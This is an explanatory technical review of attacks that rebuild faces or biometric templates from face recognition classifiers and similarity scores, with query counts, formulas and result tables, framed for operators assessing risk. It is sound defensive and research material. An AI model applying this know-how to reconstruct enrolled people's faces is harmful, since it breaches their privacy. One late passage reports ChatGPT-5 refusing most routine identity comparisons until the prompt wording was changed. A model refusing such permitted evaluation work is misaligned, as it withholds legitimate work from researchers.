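The attacker submits 2,500 generated faces and records all the scores. The attacker then builds a copy of the classifier from a downloaded face recognition model trained on other people. Because this model can already extract facial features, only its last two layers need retraining to reproduce the recorded scores. A full-access attack on the copy produces a first version of Ana's face, and a search of about 1,000 queries on the real classifier refines it. The total is 3,500 queries for one person and 52,500 for 50 people, about 5% of what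 MIRROR uses for the same 50. Li and colleagues report that commercial face recognition costs $0.001 or more per call, so reconstructing one person's face would cost about $3.50 at the lowest price.

The main difficulty is that the generated faces are spread unevenly over the enrolled people. When Li and colleagues submitted 20,000 of them to a classifier with 8,631 people, 66% of those people were never the top answer, and only 9% were the top answer five times or more. Doubling the number of faces mostly added more for people who already had many. This imbalance is the "long tail" in the paper's title. The training procedure compensates by also using the lower-ranked scores. Someone who never comes first may still appear often in the top ten, so the procedure weights each example by how often its top-ranked person appears there. It also trains three versions of the final layers and encourages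 their outputs to differ, so that they learn different information.

Even so, the copies were poor classifiers. In one test with 2,500 queries, the copy put the right person first for only 9% of real photos, compared with 3% for a basic copy, though this was still enough to help the search. The table gives attack accuracy on downloaded classifiers trained on two large datasets. The generators were trained on CelebA or FFHQ, a varied collection of portraits from Flickr. The ranges cover different target networks and, for SMILE, different networks as the basis of the copy.

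| Private dataset | People | Generator's photos | MIRROR, query-only | RLB-MI | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 8,631 | CelebA | 24–27% | 41–43% | 39–50% |
| VGGFace2 | 8,631 | FFHQ | 45–55% | 63–71% | 69–90% |
| CASIA | 10,575 | CelebA | 16–29% | 0–16% | 38–52% |
| CASIA | 10,575 | FFHQ | 22–47% | 16–53% | 38–65% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 people per test, so one person changes a result by about two percentage points and some of the differences on VGGFace2 are negligible. The advantage on CASIA is clearer. These tests are closer to real conditions than the CelebA ones, because the classifiers cover thousands of people and the generator's photos come from a different source. But the attack used the outputs for every enrolled person, and few services would return thousands of them with each answer.

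### When the service returns only a name

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* that some operators hide the scores as a defence. The attacker can then no longer watch a score rise gradually as a face comes to resemble Ana's, and sees only a name, which stays the same until the face crosses the boundary between her and somebody else.

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, used the boundary itself as a guide. Their method, BREP-MI, assumes that the most typical face for Ana lies deep inside her region, far from any boundary. It starts from a generated face that the classifier already names as Ana, and tests N points on a sphere of radius R around it. The direction of the next step is

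d = (1/N) × [Φ(z + Ru₁)u₁ + … + Φ(z + Ru_N)u_N]

where each u is a random direction of length 1, and Φ is 0 if the answer is "Ana" and −1 if it is anyone else. Suppose there are only two dimensions and four test points, up, down, left and right, and only the left one comes back as "Ben". The step then points right, away from Ben. Once every point on the sphere comes back as "Ana", the method enlarges the sphere and continues until it can't fit a larger one.

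With 1,000 people in CelebA, BREP-MI reached 58–73% in Han and colleagues' tests, more than MIRROR achieved with scores. It needs about 60,000 queries per person, based on Liu, Zhang and colleagues' total of 18 million for 300 people.

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, got further by copying the classifier. Their method, LOKT, uses the names that the target returns to train a generator, uses the generator to train substitute models, and then runs full-access attacks on the substitutes. Its accuracy on CelebA was 87–94%, higher than RLB-MI or P2I, which both use scores. It needed about 42,000 queries per person, and its accuracy fell to 45–60% when Liu, Zhang and colleagues reran it with fewer queries. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) also works from names alone. It uses them to train a diffusion model, a newer type of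 image generator, which produces a face for a given name without any search.

For a classifier with 1,000 people, hiding the scores therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. With many more people, finding a starting point becomes a serious obstacle. BREP-MI can't begin reconstructing Ana's face until the classifier labels some generated face "Ana". In the VGGFace2 test, 84–88% of the people had no match among 2,500 generated faces, and more than half still had none among 40,000. Li and colleagues concluded that attacking every person by name alone was not feasible in their setting.

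The people who received faces were partly the same across generators. Li and colleagues listed the 300 people who received the most faces from each of two generators. With 40,000 faces, the lists shared 63 names, compared with about ten expected by chance. Some people are evidently easier to reach than others, so an average success rate can understate the risk to them.

### When the public faces differ from the private ones

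In most of the CelebA tests so far, the public and private photos came from the same dataset. The people were different, but all were celebrities and the photos were framed the same way. A real attacker will rarely have such a close match. The next table shows the results of attacking Face.evoLVe, a network trained on CelebA, when researchers replaced the public CelebA photos with photos from FFHQ.

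| Method | Access | Public photos from CelebA | Public photos from FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | full model | 25% | 10% |
| KED-MI | full model | 74% | 43% |
| MIRROR | scores | 53% | 27% |
| RLB-MI | scores | 79% | 43% |
| P2I | scores | 83% | 50% |
| BREP-MI | names | 72% | 41% |

The P2I figures come from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, and the others from Han and colleagues. Han and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ in how they crop faces and in the ages and genders they include, and that light and background may matter too. The drop was smaller on the other datasets. RLB-MI went from 47.5% to 38.5% on FaceScrub, and from 42% to 40% on PubFig83, a difference of one person in 50. Results also vary between laboratories. With FFHQ photos and PubFig83 as the target, RLB-MI scored 40% in its own paper and 62% when Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on classifiers they had trained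 themselves.

The variety of a generator's training photos can matter as much as their similarity to the private photos. On VGGFace2, neither generator matched the private photos, yet all three query-only methods did much better with FFHQ than with CelebA. Li and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of faces in FFHQ, which leaves fewer enrolled people without a similar generated face. A more powerful generator trained on the same photos made little difference.

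For a classifier trained on staff photos, the FFHQ figures are the better guide to what these query-only methods can do, since the attacker probably has no public photos taken in the same way. The classifier could still reveal more than those figures suggest. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the full-access method PLG-MI scored 97–100% on CelebA with matching photos and 86–97% with FFHQ. The classifiers therefore contained enough information to identify nearly everyone, so much of the other methods' drop with FFHQ probably comes from the limits of their searches.

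## Rebuilding an enrolled face from similarity scores

A gallery system normally holds only Ana's template, not a model trained on her photos. But every similarity score for Ana depends on that template, and an attacker who can only query the system can exploit the scores in two ways. One is to alter an image repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise the score. This requires no knowledge of the extractor, but it usually takes tens of thousands of queries. The other is to treat each score as a measurement of the template and calculate the template from the measurements. About a hundred scores can be enough, provided the attacker has an extractor that works much like the one under attack.

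### Hill climbing

Researchers call the first approach hill climbing. The attacker starts from some face, makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises and repeats. In *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, Adler (2003) tried this on commercial software. Adler had the target's ID number in the database, a collection of other people's photos and permission to request match scores. The method did not require reading a template. Vendors at the time said nobody could recreate an image from a template, partly because templates were only a few hundred bytes long and had secret formats.

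The program began with a photo from the collection and worked through 300 eigenfaces. For each one, it tried adding six small amounts to the image and kept the amount with the best score. The score levelled off after about 2,500 rounds, or roughly 15,000 queries. In Adler's example it rose from 0.72, which for that software indicated two very different people, to 0.94, a very probable match. Adler tested three commercial algorithms with ten starting faces, and the final image always passed at an FMR of 0.1%.

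The eyebrows, nose and mouth changed most. The width of the face, the hair and the ears changed little from the starting photo, probably because the template doesn't record them. Each result therefore mixed the target's features with those of the stranger in the starting photo. To reduce the stranger's influence, Adler averaged the results from four starting photos. Adler judged that the average had obvious flaws but also showed the target's main features. There was no recognition test like the one in 2015, so the experiment is better evidence that the images can be used for impersonation than that they look like the target.

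Adler also pointed out that encrypting the stored templates doesn't stop the attack, because the system still compares them and returns the score. Unlike a password check, which reveals only whether a guess was right, a match score also reveals how close it was. Adler's example was an agency that is allowed to compare its own records with a database of wanted persons. With access to the scores, the agency could reconstruct the faces of the people in the database.

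### From 300,000 queries to 40,000

Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) used hill climbing on ArcFace, building up an image from soft grey blobs. They also tried waves, polynomials and random noise, but only the blobs worked well. They think this is because blobs are smooth, which keeps the search away from fine patterns that raise the score without forming a recognizable image. After 300,000 queries, the average cosine similarity between reconstruction and target was 0.90 when measured with ArcFace, but only 0.45 with FaceNet, a separate network not used in the search. The method also used the length of the target's template before scaling, which an ordinary service doesn't return.

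The experiment included 100 people from ArcFace's training photos and 100 people who weren't in them. The results were nearly the same for both groups. ArcFace gave average cosines of 0.89 for people in the training photos and 0.90 for the others, and FaceNet gave 0.42 and 0.45. The scores can therefore leak an enrolled person's face even if the extractor was never trained on that person.

A year later, *Darker than Black-Box* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2021) replaced the blobs with 1,024 eigenfaces. Mixtures of eigenfaces look roughly like faces, so the search could use the score alone and no longer needed the template's length. With 50,000 queries, greyscale images reached an average cosine similarity of 0.98 on ArcFace and 0.63 on FaceNet.

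The search sometimes got stuck on the wrong person's face, where no small change improved the score. To avoid this, Razzhigaev and colleagues started the search ten times and continued only the run whose score rose fastest. They had noticed that scores tended to rise faster from the beginning in runs that were approaching the right person's face.

The newest version, *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, makes fuller use of each score. At every step it picks a random direction in the space of eigenfaces and requests scores for two images, one a short distance in that direction and one the same distance in the opposite direction. It then moves towards the higher score by an amount proportional to the difference between the two scores. A complete search takes about 20,000 steps and therefore needs 40,000 queries. The paper gives the total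 as 20,000 in one place, and other researchers repeat that lower figure in their comparisons.

Both eigenface papers tested their reconstructions on pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photos of public figures. They replaced one photo in each same-person pair with its reconstruction and measured how often a network could still tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

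| Test | Queries per face | Accuracy on ArcFace (attacked) | Accuracy on FaceNet (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, real photos | none | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| 2021, reconstructions | 50,000 | 99.8% | 94.6% |
| 2025, real photos | none | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 2025, reconstructions | 40,000 | 99.8% | 92.2% |

ArcFace matched the reconstructions as accurately as real photos. FaceNet's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points in the 2021 test and 7 in the 2025 test, so the newer method needed fewer queries but didn't clearly reproduce the face better. FaceNet's accuracy fell more, from 95.7% to 83.2%, when the 2025 researchers used harder pairs that combine a frontal view with a profile. The tests use whichever threshold best separates matching from non-matching pairs, so the percentages don't show how often a reconstruction would pass the strict threshold of a bank or border gate.

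More queries can make the likeness worse. In the 2025 experiments, similarity measured by ArcFace was still rising after 45,000 steps, but similarity measured by FaceNet levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and then tended to fall, probably because the search had begun to fit peculiarities of ArcFace. The researchers acknowledge that people may not find the images faithful, and that 40,000 queries may be impractical against a service that limits how often a user can query it.

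### Each score is an equation

Hill climbing uses scores only to choose the next image. The number itself contains more information. For templates of length 1, the cosine formula reduces to

s = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f_d q_d

where f is the stored template, q is the template of the submitted image and d is the number of entries. If the attacker knows q, the only unknowns are the entries of f, and the score gives one linear equation in them. With d such equations from sufficiently different images, the attacker can solve for the whole template.

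Suppose the stored template has two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker submits an image whose template is (1, 0), and the score is 0.6. The first equation is

1 × f₁ + 0 × f₂ = 0.6

so f₁ is 0.6. A second image has the template (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.96:

0.8 × f₁ + 0.6 × f₂ = 0.96

Substituting 0.6 for f₁ leaves 0.6 × f₂ = 0.48, so f₂ is 0.8. The two scores determine the template exactly, without a step-by-step search.

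The choice of images affects how much small errors in the scores change the result. If the second score came back as 0.97, the attacker would calculate f₂ as 0.817, an error of 0.017. An error of 0.01 in the score would cause an error of 0.01 in f₂ if the second image's template were at right angles to the first, at (0, 1), but an error of 0.1 if it were almost parallel to the first, at (0.995, 0.1).

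Systems that return squared distances leak in the same way. The squared distance between f and q is

s = ‖f‖² − 2(f₁q₁ + … + f_d q_d) + ‖q‖²

The first term is unknown but the same in every equation, so subtracting one equation from each of the others removes it. An attacker who doesn't know the length of f therefore needs one extra score, for a total of 513 if the template has 512 numbers.

The idea predates deep learning. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* (Bassit et al., 2025) credits the first attack of this type to Mohanty and colleagues, who published it in the mid-2000s. The recognition software of that time didn't necessarily compare templates by a simple cosine, so Mohanty and colleagues first built a linear approximation of the software's behaviour, then used scores from a fixed set of other people's photos to locate the target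 within it. The attack is easier with modern extractors because many produce templates designed to be compared by cosine.

Unlike in hill climbing, the attacker has to know q, the template that the system computes for each submitted image. If the operator uses an extractor that anyone can download, the attacker can compute every q exactly. Otherwise the attacker needs a substitute extractor that arranges faces in a similar way.

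### Why a hundred scores can be enough

Recovering 512 independent numbers exactly takes 512 scores, but passing as Ana takes fewer because a match doesn't require a cosine of 1. Kim and colleagues estimated the threshold for an FMR of one in a million on four open extractors. They repeatedly drew 4,096 people from a large public dataset and compared one photo of each person with the photos of all the others. Each draw gives about 8.4 million different-person pairs, of which about eight should score above the threshold. The four cosine thresholds ranged from 0.52 to 0.55.

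Few strangers come near a cosine of 0.52 with Ana's template, even though that allows an angle as wide as 59 degrees. Two directions picked at random in 512 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine typically about 0.04 above or below zero. An attacker who has measured even part of Ana's template can reach 0.52 much more easily.

To see how much of the template is needed, split it into two parts, f = p + h. The part p lies in the space spanned by the templates of the submitted images, and the scores determine it completely. The part h is at right angles to all of those templates and has no effect on any score. The attacker's best guess is p scaled to length 1. Its cosine with the true template is

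cos θ = p · (p + h) / ‖p‖ = ‖p‖

because p · h is zero. The guess is as good as the determined part is long.

In a small example, the template is (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) and two scores reveal the first two numbers. The attacker knows nothing about the third and sets it to zero. The known part has a length of about 0.94, so the guess has a cosine of 0.94 with the real template and passes easily.

If templates have 512 numbers and those of the 100 images point in random directions, the scores determine on average 100/512 of the enrolled template's squared length. The square root of that is 0.44, which is below the threshold. With random directions, it would take about 138 scores to reach 0.52 and about 155 to reach 0.55.

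Templates of real faces vary much more along some directions than others, and scores that measure those directions reveal more about the target template. When Kim and colleagues used the 100 directions along which one extractor's templates varied most, the average cosine with the target rose to 0.64. Those 100 measurements captured about 41% of the target template's squared length, compared with 20% for random directions.

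### Tests with the right extractor

Bassit and colleagues tested the argument with an ArcFace extractor that the attacker also had, so every q was exact. For each of 200 people, they increased the number of scores until the recovered template matched another photo of the same person. At an FMR of 0.1%, the median was 50 scores, the smallest number they tried. At 0.01% it was 55 to 60, and at 0.001% it was 130 to 192, depending on how the system rounded its numbers. Because these are medians, about half of the attempts needed more scores, although the paper's summary describes the result as 100% success. With 400 unrounded scores, the recovered templates passed as often as genuine photos at all three FMRs.

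The study examined encrypted galleries, in which one company stores encrypted templates and another decrypts only the scores. The second company can carry out the attack without breaking the encryption or departing from the agreed procedure, as expected from Adler's argument.

Bassit and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that exposes people who aren't enrolled. An attacker who can see the scores enrols several hundred artificial faces in advance. When a visitor later looks into the camera, the search compares them with the whole gallery and produces a score for every artificial face. Those scores give the attacker enough equations to recover the visitor's template from a single query. An assessor should therefore ask who can enrol faces and see the full list of scores, as well as who can send queries.

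Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, needed fewer scores. With access to the extractor and well-chosen queries, they recovered 512-number templates almost exactly from about 50 scores. They also recovered templates from yes-or-no answers, but this took many more queries (see *Limiting what the answers reveal*).

Fifty linear equations can't determine 512 independent numbers, so the result is possible only if nearly all the variation between those templates lies in about 50 directions. In the extractor that Kim and colleagues examined, the best 100 directions covered less than half of the templates' squared length. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the extractors differ greatly in how concentrated their templates are. An operator should measure this concentration on its own extractor rather than rely on either figure.

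Rahimi and colleagues also let the attacker submit templates directly. A service that accepts only photos is harder to attack, because the attacker needs a real or artificial face for each measurement and has to turn the final template into a face.

### A hundred queries against Amazon's service

Two papers from overlapping teams applied the geometric argument to commercial services without access to their extractors. In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked services from Amazon, Face++ and Kairos, as well as five open models. Their method relies on the observation that well-trained extractors arrange faces similarly, so if one places two faces close together, another probably does too. The attacker can therefore compute the templates of the submitted images with a downloaded extractor and treat the service's scores as if they came from that extractor.

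The attacker submits 100 face images chosen in advance, with templates nearly at right angles to one another. The attacker then uses the similarity scores to solve for an approximate template of the enrolled face, and a neural network converts that template into a face image. Since no query depends on an earlier answer, the same 100 images can be used to target any enrolled person. Amazon Rekognition accepted more than 20% of the reconstructions as matches, and an open model called CosFace accepted more than 96%.

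The Amazon result used the default threshold of 80. Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. When Kim and colleagues reran the 2024 attack at that setting two years later, it almost always failed. They then improved each stage of the calculation and tested both versions on the same Amazon model. For each person, they enrolled one photo, ran the attack with 100 queries and checked whether Amazon accepted the reconstructed face as the same person. The LFW results were as follows:

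| Attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method, original results | 27.0% | 13.9% | not given |
| 2024 method, rerun in 2026 | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| 2026 method | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

The new method succeeded slightly more often at threshold 99 on two other sets of photos, with 95.2% on one that includes profile views and 96.9% on one with large age differences. Success at thresholds 80 and 90 was already close to 100% with 60 queries. At 99 it stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose steeply. The three older attacks that Kim and colleagues compared, which search step by step, succeeded only about 1% of the time with 100 queries, even at a looser FMR of one in 10,000.

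On open models at an FMR of one in a million, the attack's success rate was 89.3% on TopoFR, 84.9% on SphereFace-R and 32.6% on ViT-KPRPE, which differs from the attacker's extractor in architecture, training photos and training method. A high threshold alone therefore doesn't ensure protection, and a result for one extractor is weak evidence about another.

The figure of 100 queries covers only comparisons with the enrolled person. The improved method also uses scores between pairs of the attacker's own images, and 100 images make 4,950 pairs. The attacker needs to collect these pairwise scores only once per service and can reuse them for everyone enrolled there. In a test with an older conversion network, the attack succeeded 56.1% of the time at threshold 99 with these scores and 46.7% without them.

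The test conditions also favoured the attacker in some ways. Kim and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the same photo they had attacked, whereas Bassit and colleagues required a match with a different photo of the person. Kim's team also sent the images directly to Amazon's software. At a real door, an attacker would have to show a print or a screen to a camera, and the system might check for a live person. Bassit and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reconstructions from stolen templates, printed or shown on an iPad, fooled a system about 85% of the time at an FMR of 0.001%. That suggests a camera alone isn't much protection, but Kim's team didn't test their own images this way.

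### Three errors that a defender can measure

To find out why the 2024 attack failed at high thresholds, Kim and colleagues divided the gap between the target's template and the final image's template into three errors:

- **Mismatch between extractors.** The attacker treats the service's scores as cosines from a different extractor. Any disagreement between the two puts an error into every equation.
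- **The unmeasured part of the template.** This is h in the derivation above, the part that has no effect on the scores.
- **Conversion to an image.** The network that turns the calculated template into a face doesn't produce a face with exactly that template.

They removed the errors one after another and measured the average cosine between the result and the target. The first row is for an attack on ViT-KPRPE, and the others are for attacks on the attacker's own extractor.

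| Errors remaining | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.33 |
| Unmeasured part and conversion | 0.46 |
| Unmeasured part only | 0.53 |
| Unmeasured part only, with the best 100 directions | 0.64 |

With all three errors, about 0.2% of the results passed at a false match rate of one in a million. In the last row, more than 97% passed.

An operator can measure the first error by comparing its own extractor with public ones that anyone can download. It computes the similarity of every pair in a large set of test faces with each extractor, then checks how closely the results agree. Close agreement means an attacker has a good substitute. The operator should test several public extractors, because the attacker can choose among them. An operator that runs a downloaded extractor unchanged doesn't need this test, since the mismatch is zero if the attacker picks the same one.

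The second error depends on how concentrated the templates are. The operator can find the 100 directions along which a large set of templates varies most, and calculate how much of each enrolled template's length they cover. If the average is well above the system's threshold, 100 accurate scores will often be enough to pass. The operator should also check the result for each person, because some people can be much more exposed than the average.

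This second error mattered most in the Amazon tests. With the older conversion network, correcting for the mismatch alone raised success at threshold 99 from 0.3% to 2.8%, while measuring better directions alone raised it to 46.7%. TopoFR and SphereFace-R were easier to attack than the extractor the attacker actually had, on which success was 76.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the uneven spread of templates. The section *Changing the model so that its scores reveal less* describes their tests of extractors designed to increase the first two errors.

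An operator can estimate the third error by converting templates into faces with a published network, extracting new templates from those faces and comparing them with the originals. In the 2026 experiments, the average cosine similarity in this test was 0.88 for the older network and 0.98 for the new one. Switching to the new network also produced the final rise in success against Amazon, from 56.1% to 92.8%. Because this error depends on the attacker's tools, the operator can't increase it by changing its own system, and an assessment should assume that it will be small.

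### Whether the images look like the enrolled person

Kim and colleagues describe their Amazon reconstructions as "visually dissimilar to the targets", even though some scored higher than a second genuine photo of the same person. The 92.8% therefore measures how often the images succeed at impersonation, not whether an attacker with 100 scores can find out what Ana looks like.

Accounts of the earlier attack give a different impression. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their reconstructions captured identifiable features, citing tests with other recognition models and measures of image similarity. Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* reported that the method produced "similar-looking images" from 100 queries. Passing a second recognition model is some evidence of likeness but, as the 2026 remark shows, it isn't enough.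 The geometric attack works because extractors agree with one another, so an image can pass several of them and still look wrong to a person.

Bassit and colleagues, by contrast, judged their reconstructions good enough to recognise someone or form a reasonable idea of their appearance. They used at least 512 scores for these images and had the right extractor. Without rounding, the recovered templates produced faces that looked identical to those from the original templates. With 100 scores and a substitute extractor, most of the template remains unknown, and the conversion network fills in the rest of the face from what it learned about other people. The number of scores an attacker can collect may therefore determine whether the image only works for impersonation or also resembles the enrolled person.

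A recovered template can reveal a person's gender even if no image is rebuilt from it. In the same study, a program that guesses gender was right 89.6% of the time on templates recovered from 512 unrounded scores, compared with 89.7% on the original templates.

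## Measuring whether a reconstruction succeeded

Published attack accuracies range from a few percent to nearly 100%, partly because researchers define success differently. Some ask people to judge the reconstructed images, while others use a second classifier, the distance between templates or a recognition system's decision. The same images can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Asking people

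Showing a reconstruction to people is the most direct way to find out whether it is a likeness, but the result depends on what they are asked. In a line-up, participants see the reconstruction next to photos of several people and pick the one who matches. If there are five photos and the right person is always among them, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The other four faces also affect the result, because randomly chosen ones, like those used in 2015, are easier to rule out than lookalikes.

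A yes-or-no question has no such baseline. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) used one to test reconstructions from vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. The researchers trained four of these models to name the 530 people in FaceScrub and reconstructed the faces with full access to the models. Participants saw each reconstruction next to four real photos of the target and said whether it showed the same person. The table compares their answers with two automatic tests: a second classifier trained on the same people, and a general-purpose AI model that answered the same yes-or-no question.

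| Model attacked | Second classifier | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 37.6% | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | 25.1% | 55.1% | 53.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.6% | 47.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.2% | 32.0% | 54.5% |

The automatic results differ widely between models, while the human results hardly change. Participants who were guessing would also say yes about half the time. To rule out guessing, the researchers would need to know how often the same participants said yes to a reconstruction of somebody else. The published human results cover only reconstructions paired with their intended target, so they are weak evidence that people recognised anyone.

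### A second classifier trained on the same people

Most of the attack accuracies in *Searching among realistic faces instead of pixels* come from a second classifier trained on the same photos as the target, usually with a different network design. This test dates from the 2020 paper on GMI. It takes few resources and is repeatable, but it relies on the two classifiers having learned the same faces without learning the same mistakes.

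In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on 27 combinations of attack, target model, defence and photos, nearly all involving faces. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images and text, compare each reconstruction with four real photos of the targeted person and answer yes or no to whether they showed the same individual. They instructed it to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses.

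The table shows seven of the set-ups. The last two columns split the reconstructions by the judge's answer and give the share of each group that the second classifier accepted. PPA is the Plug and Play attack of 2022, IF-GMI is a later attack with full model access, and MetFaces is a collection of artistic portraits.

| Attack and target network | Private photos | Generator's photos | Second classifier | Judge | Classifier, where judge said yes | Classifier, where judge said no |
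|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| PPA, MobileNet-V2 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 83.4% | 47.2% | 86.7% | 80.4% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
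| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 69.8% |

In the first set-up, the success rate was 91.4% according to the second classifier and 28.4% according to the judge. The judge's highest rate across all 27 set-ups in the main results was 79.9%, and three repeat evaluations of that set-up averaged 80.7%.

The last two columns are stronger evidence against the standard test than the totals. In the first row, the second classifier accepted 94.6% of the images the judge accepted, but also 90.1% of those the judge rejected. Whether it accepts a particular image therefore gives almost no indication of whether the judge will. The same is true in the KED-MI row, even though the totals there are close.

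The two tests also rank targets differently. MobileNet-V2 leaked less than ResNet18 as measured by the second classifier, but the judge accepted far more reconstructions from MobileNet-V2 than from ResNet18.

These results weaken the earlier inference from PLG-MI's high accuracy with FFHQ photos that the classifiers contained enough information to identify nearly everyone. In Ho and colleagues' set-up, the judge accepted fewer than half of PLG-MI's FFHQ reconstructions. The attack may have found images that classifiers assign to the right person but that don't look like that person.

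The gap was smaller for BREP-MI, the attack that uses only names. When BREP-MI was used against a VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA, the second classifier accepted 80.9% of the reconstructions and the judge accepted 72.9%.

### Why an image can fool both classifiers

Ho and colleagues attribute the false successes to adversarial examples, inputs that lead a model to an answer a person would not give. In the best-known kind, a change too small for people to notice makes the model's answer change. The kind that matters here is the reverse, called Type I. The image looks quite different to a person, but the model's answer stays the same. If T is the target classifier, x a real photo of Ana and x′ the altered image, then

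T(x′) = T(x) = Ana, although a person would say that x′ does not show Ana

A failed reconstruction that still scores highly is an adversarial example by this definition. The procedures for reconstructing faces and making adversarial examples are also similar, since both repeatedly change an input to raise a fixed model's score. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on another, especially when both models have learned the same task from similar data, as the two models in the standard test have.

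A photo of Ana's double would also fit the definition, so the definition alone can't establish the cause. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment. They collected reconstructions that did not show their target, took an equal number of random FFHQ photos of strangers, and assigned each stranger a random name from FaceScrub. They then counted how many images in each group a second classifier labeled with the name attached to them.

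| Attack and private photos | Second classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Strangers' photos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The failed reconstructions contain something specific to the target that carries over to other classifiers, but the experiment doesn't show that people can't see it. The attack selected its images for a high score, while the strangers were chosen at random. A stricter control would use the strangers whom the target classifier scores highest for Ana. If the second classifier accepted many of those too, ordinary partial resemblance could explain part of the effect.

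The results for vision-language models fit Ho and colleagues' account. These targets write out a name instead of choosing one from a fixed list, so they have less in common with the second classifier, and its figures for them were lower than the judge's.

The second classifier's training can also change the result. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) scored the same saved reconstructions with two versions of one network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network, and makes it rely more on visible structure. When the target classifier had ordinary training, attack accuracy fell from 82.3% as scored by the ordinary version to 46.3% as scored by the adversarially trained one. It rose from 43.0% to 90.1% when the target had adversarial training.

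Changing the evaluator therefore reversed the ranking of the two targets. Smith and colleagues treat neither ranking as the truth. A second classifier can overstate or understate leakage, depending partly on whether it relies on the same features as the target.

### Testing the judge

An AI judge makes mistakes too. On real FaceScrub photos, Gemini said yes to 93.8% of pairs showing the same person and 4.4% of pairs showing different people. If s is the true share of successful reconstructions, the share r that the judge accepts is

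r = 0.938 × s + 0.044 × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (r − 0.044) / (0.938 − 0.044)

Corrected for the judge's errors, a measured success rate of 28.4% becomes 0.240 / 0.894, or about 27%. A measured rate of 1.6%, as in the MetFaces set-up, becomes −3%, which is impossible. A judge with these error rates would accept 4.4% of the images even if every attack had failed, so 1.6% can't be distinguished from zero.

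The correction assumes that the judge makes errors on reconstructions at the same rate as on real photos. That is doubtful, because attacks are designed to produce features that resemble the target's, and a near miss is harder to reject than a random stranger. Ho and colleagues report a better check in their supplement. They had four people assess each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The judge accepted 95.2% of the images that people accepted and 22.9% of those that people rejected.

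With these error rates, the corrected figure is much lower:

(0.284 − 0.229) / (0.952 − 0.229) ≈ 8%

The percentages are consistent with 62 images that people accepted and 153 that they rejected. The judge would have accepted 44% of those 215 images, and people 29%. With a sample of 153 rejected images, the judge's false acceptance rate of 22.9% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to about 15%. Another comparison in the supplement puts the judge's false acceptance rate at 15.1%, which would give a corrected figure of about 17%. Measured against the same human judgments, the second classifier's false acceptance rate was 43.7%.

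No single correction can apply to every set-up. In the MetFaces test, the judge accepted only 1.6% of the images, so it can't have wrongly accepted 15% or 23% of the failures there. For the PPA attack on ResNet18, the evidence supports a true success rate between almost zero and 27%. The second classifier's 91.4% is far too high anywhere in that range, and the judge's 28.4% is probably too high as well.

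The judge is consistent. Using different reference photos changed the 28.4% reading by less than a percentage point, rewording the question changed it by about three points, and switching to the newer Gemini 2.5 gave 29.1%. These checks don't measure whether its answers are right, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

The choice of judge can also limit the test. ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the comparisons until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity. Its answer was then yes for 95.2% of true pairs and 5.6% of false ones. Human labelling is the main cost of a reliable evaluation, since Gemini assessed 71,880 images for about $21. Before using such a judge, an operator should measure its errors on reconstructions that people have labelled, including many that they rejected.

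### Distances between pixels and between templates

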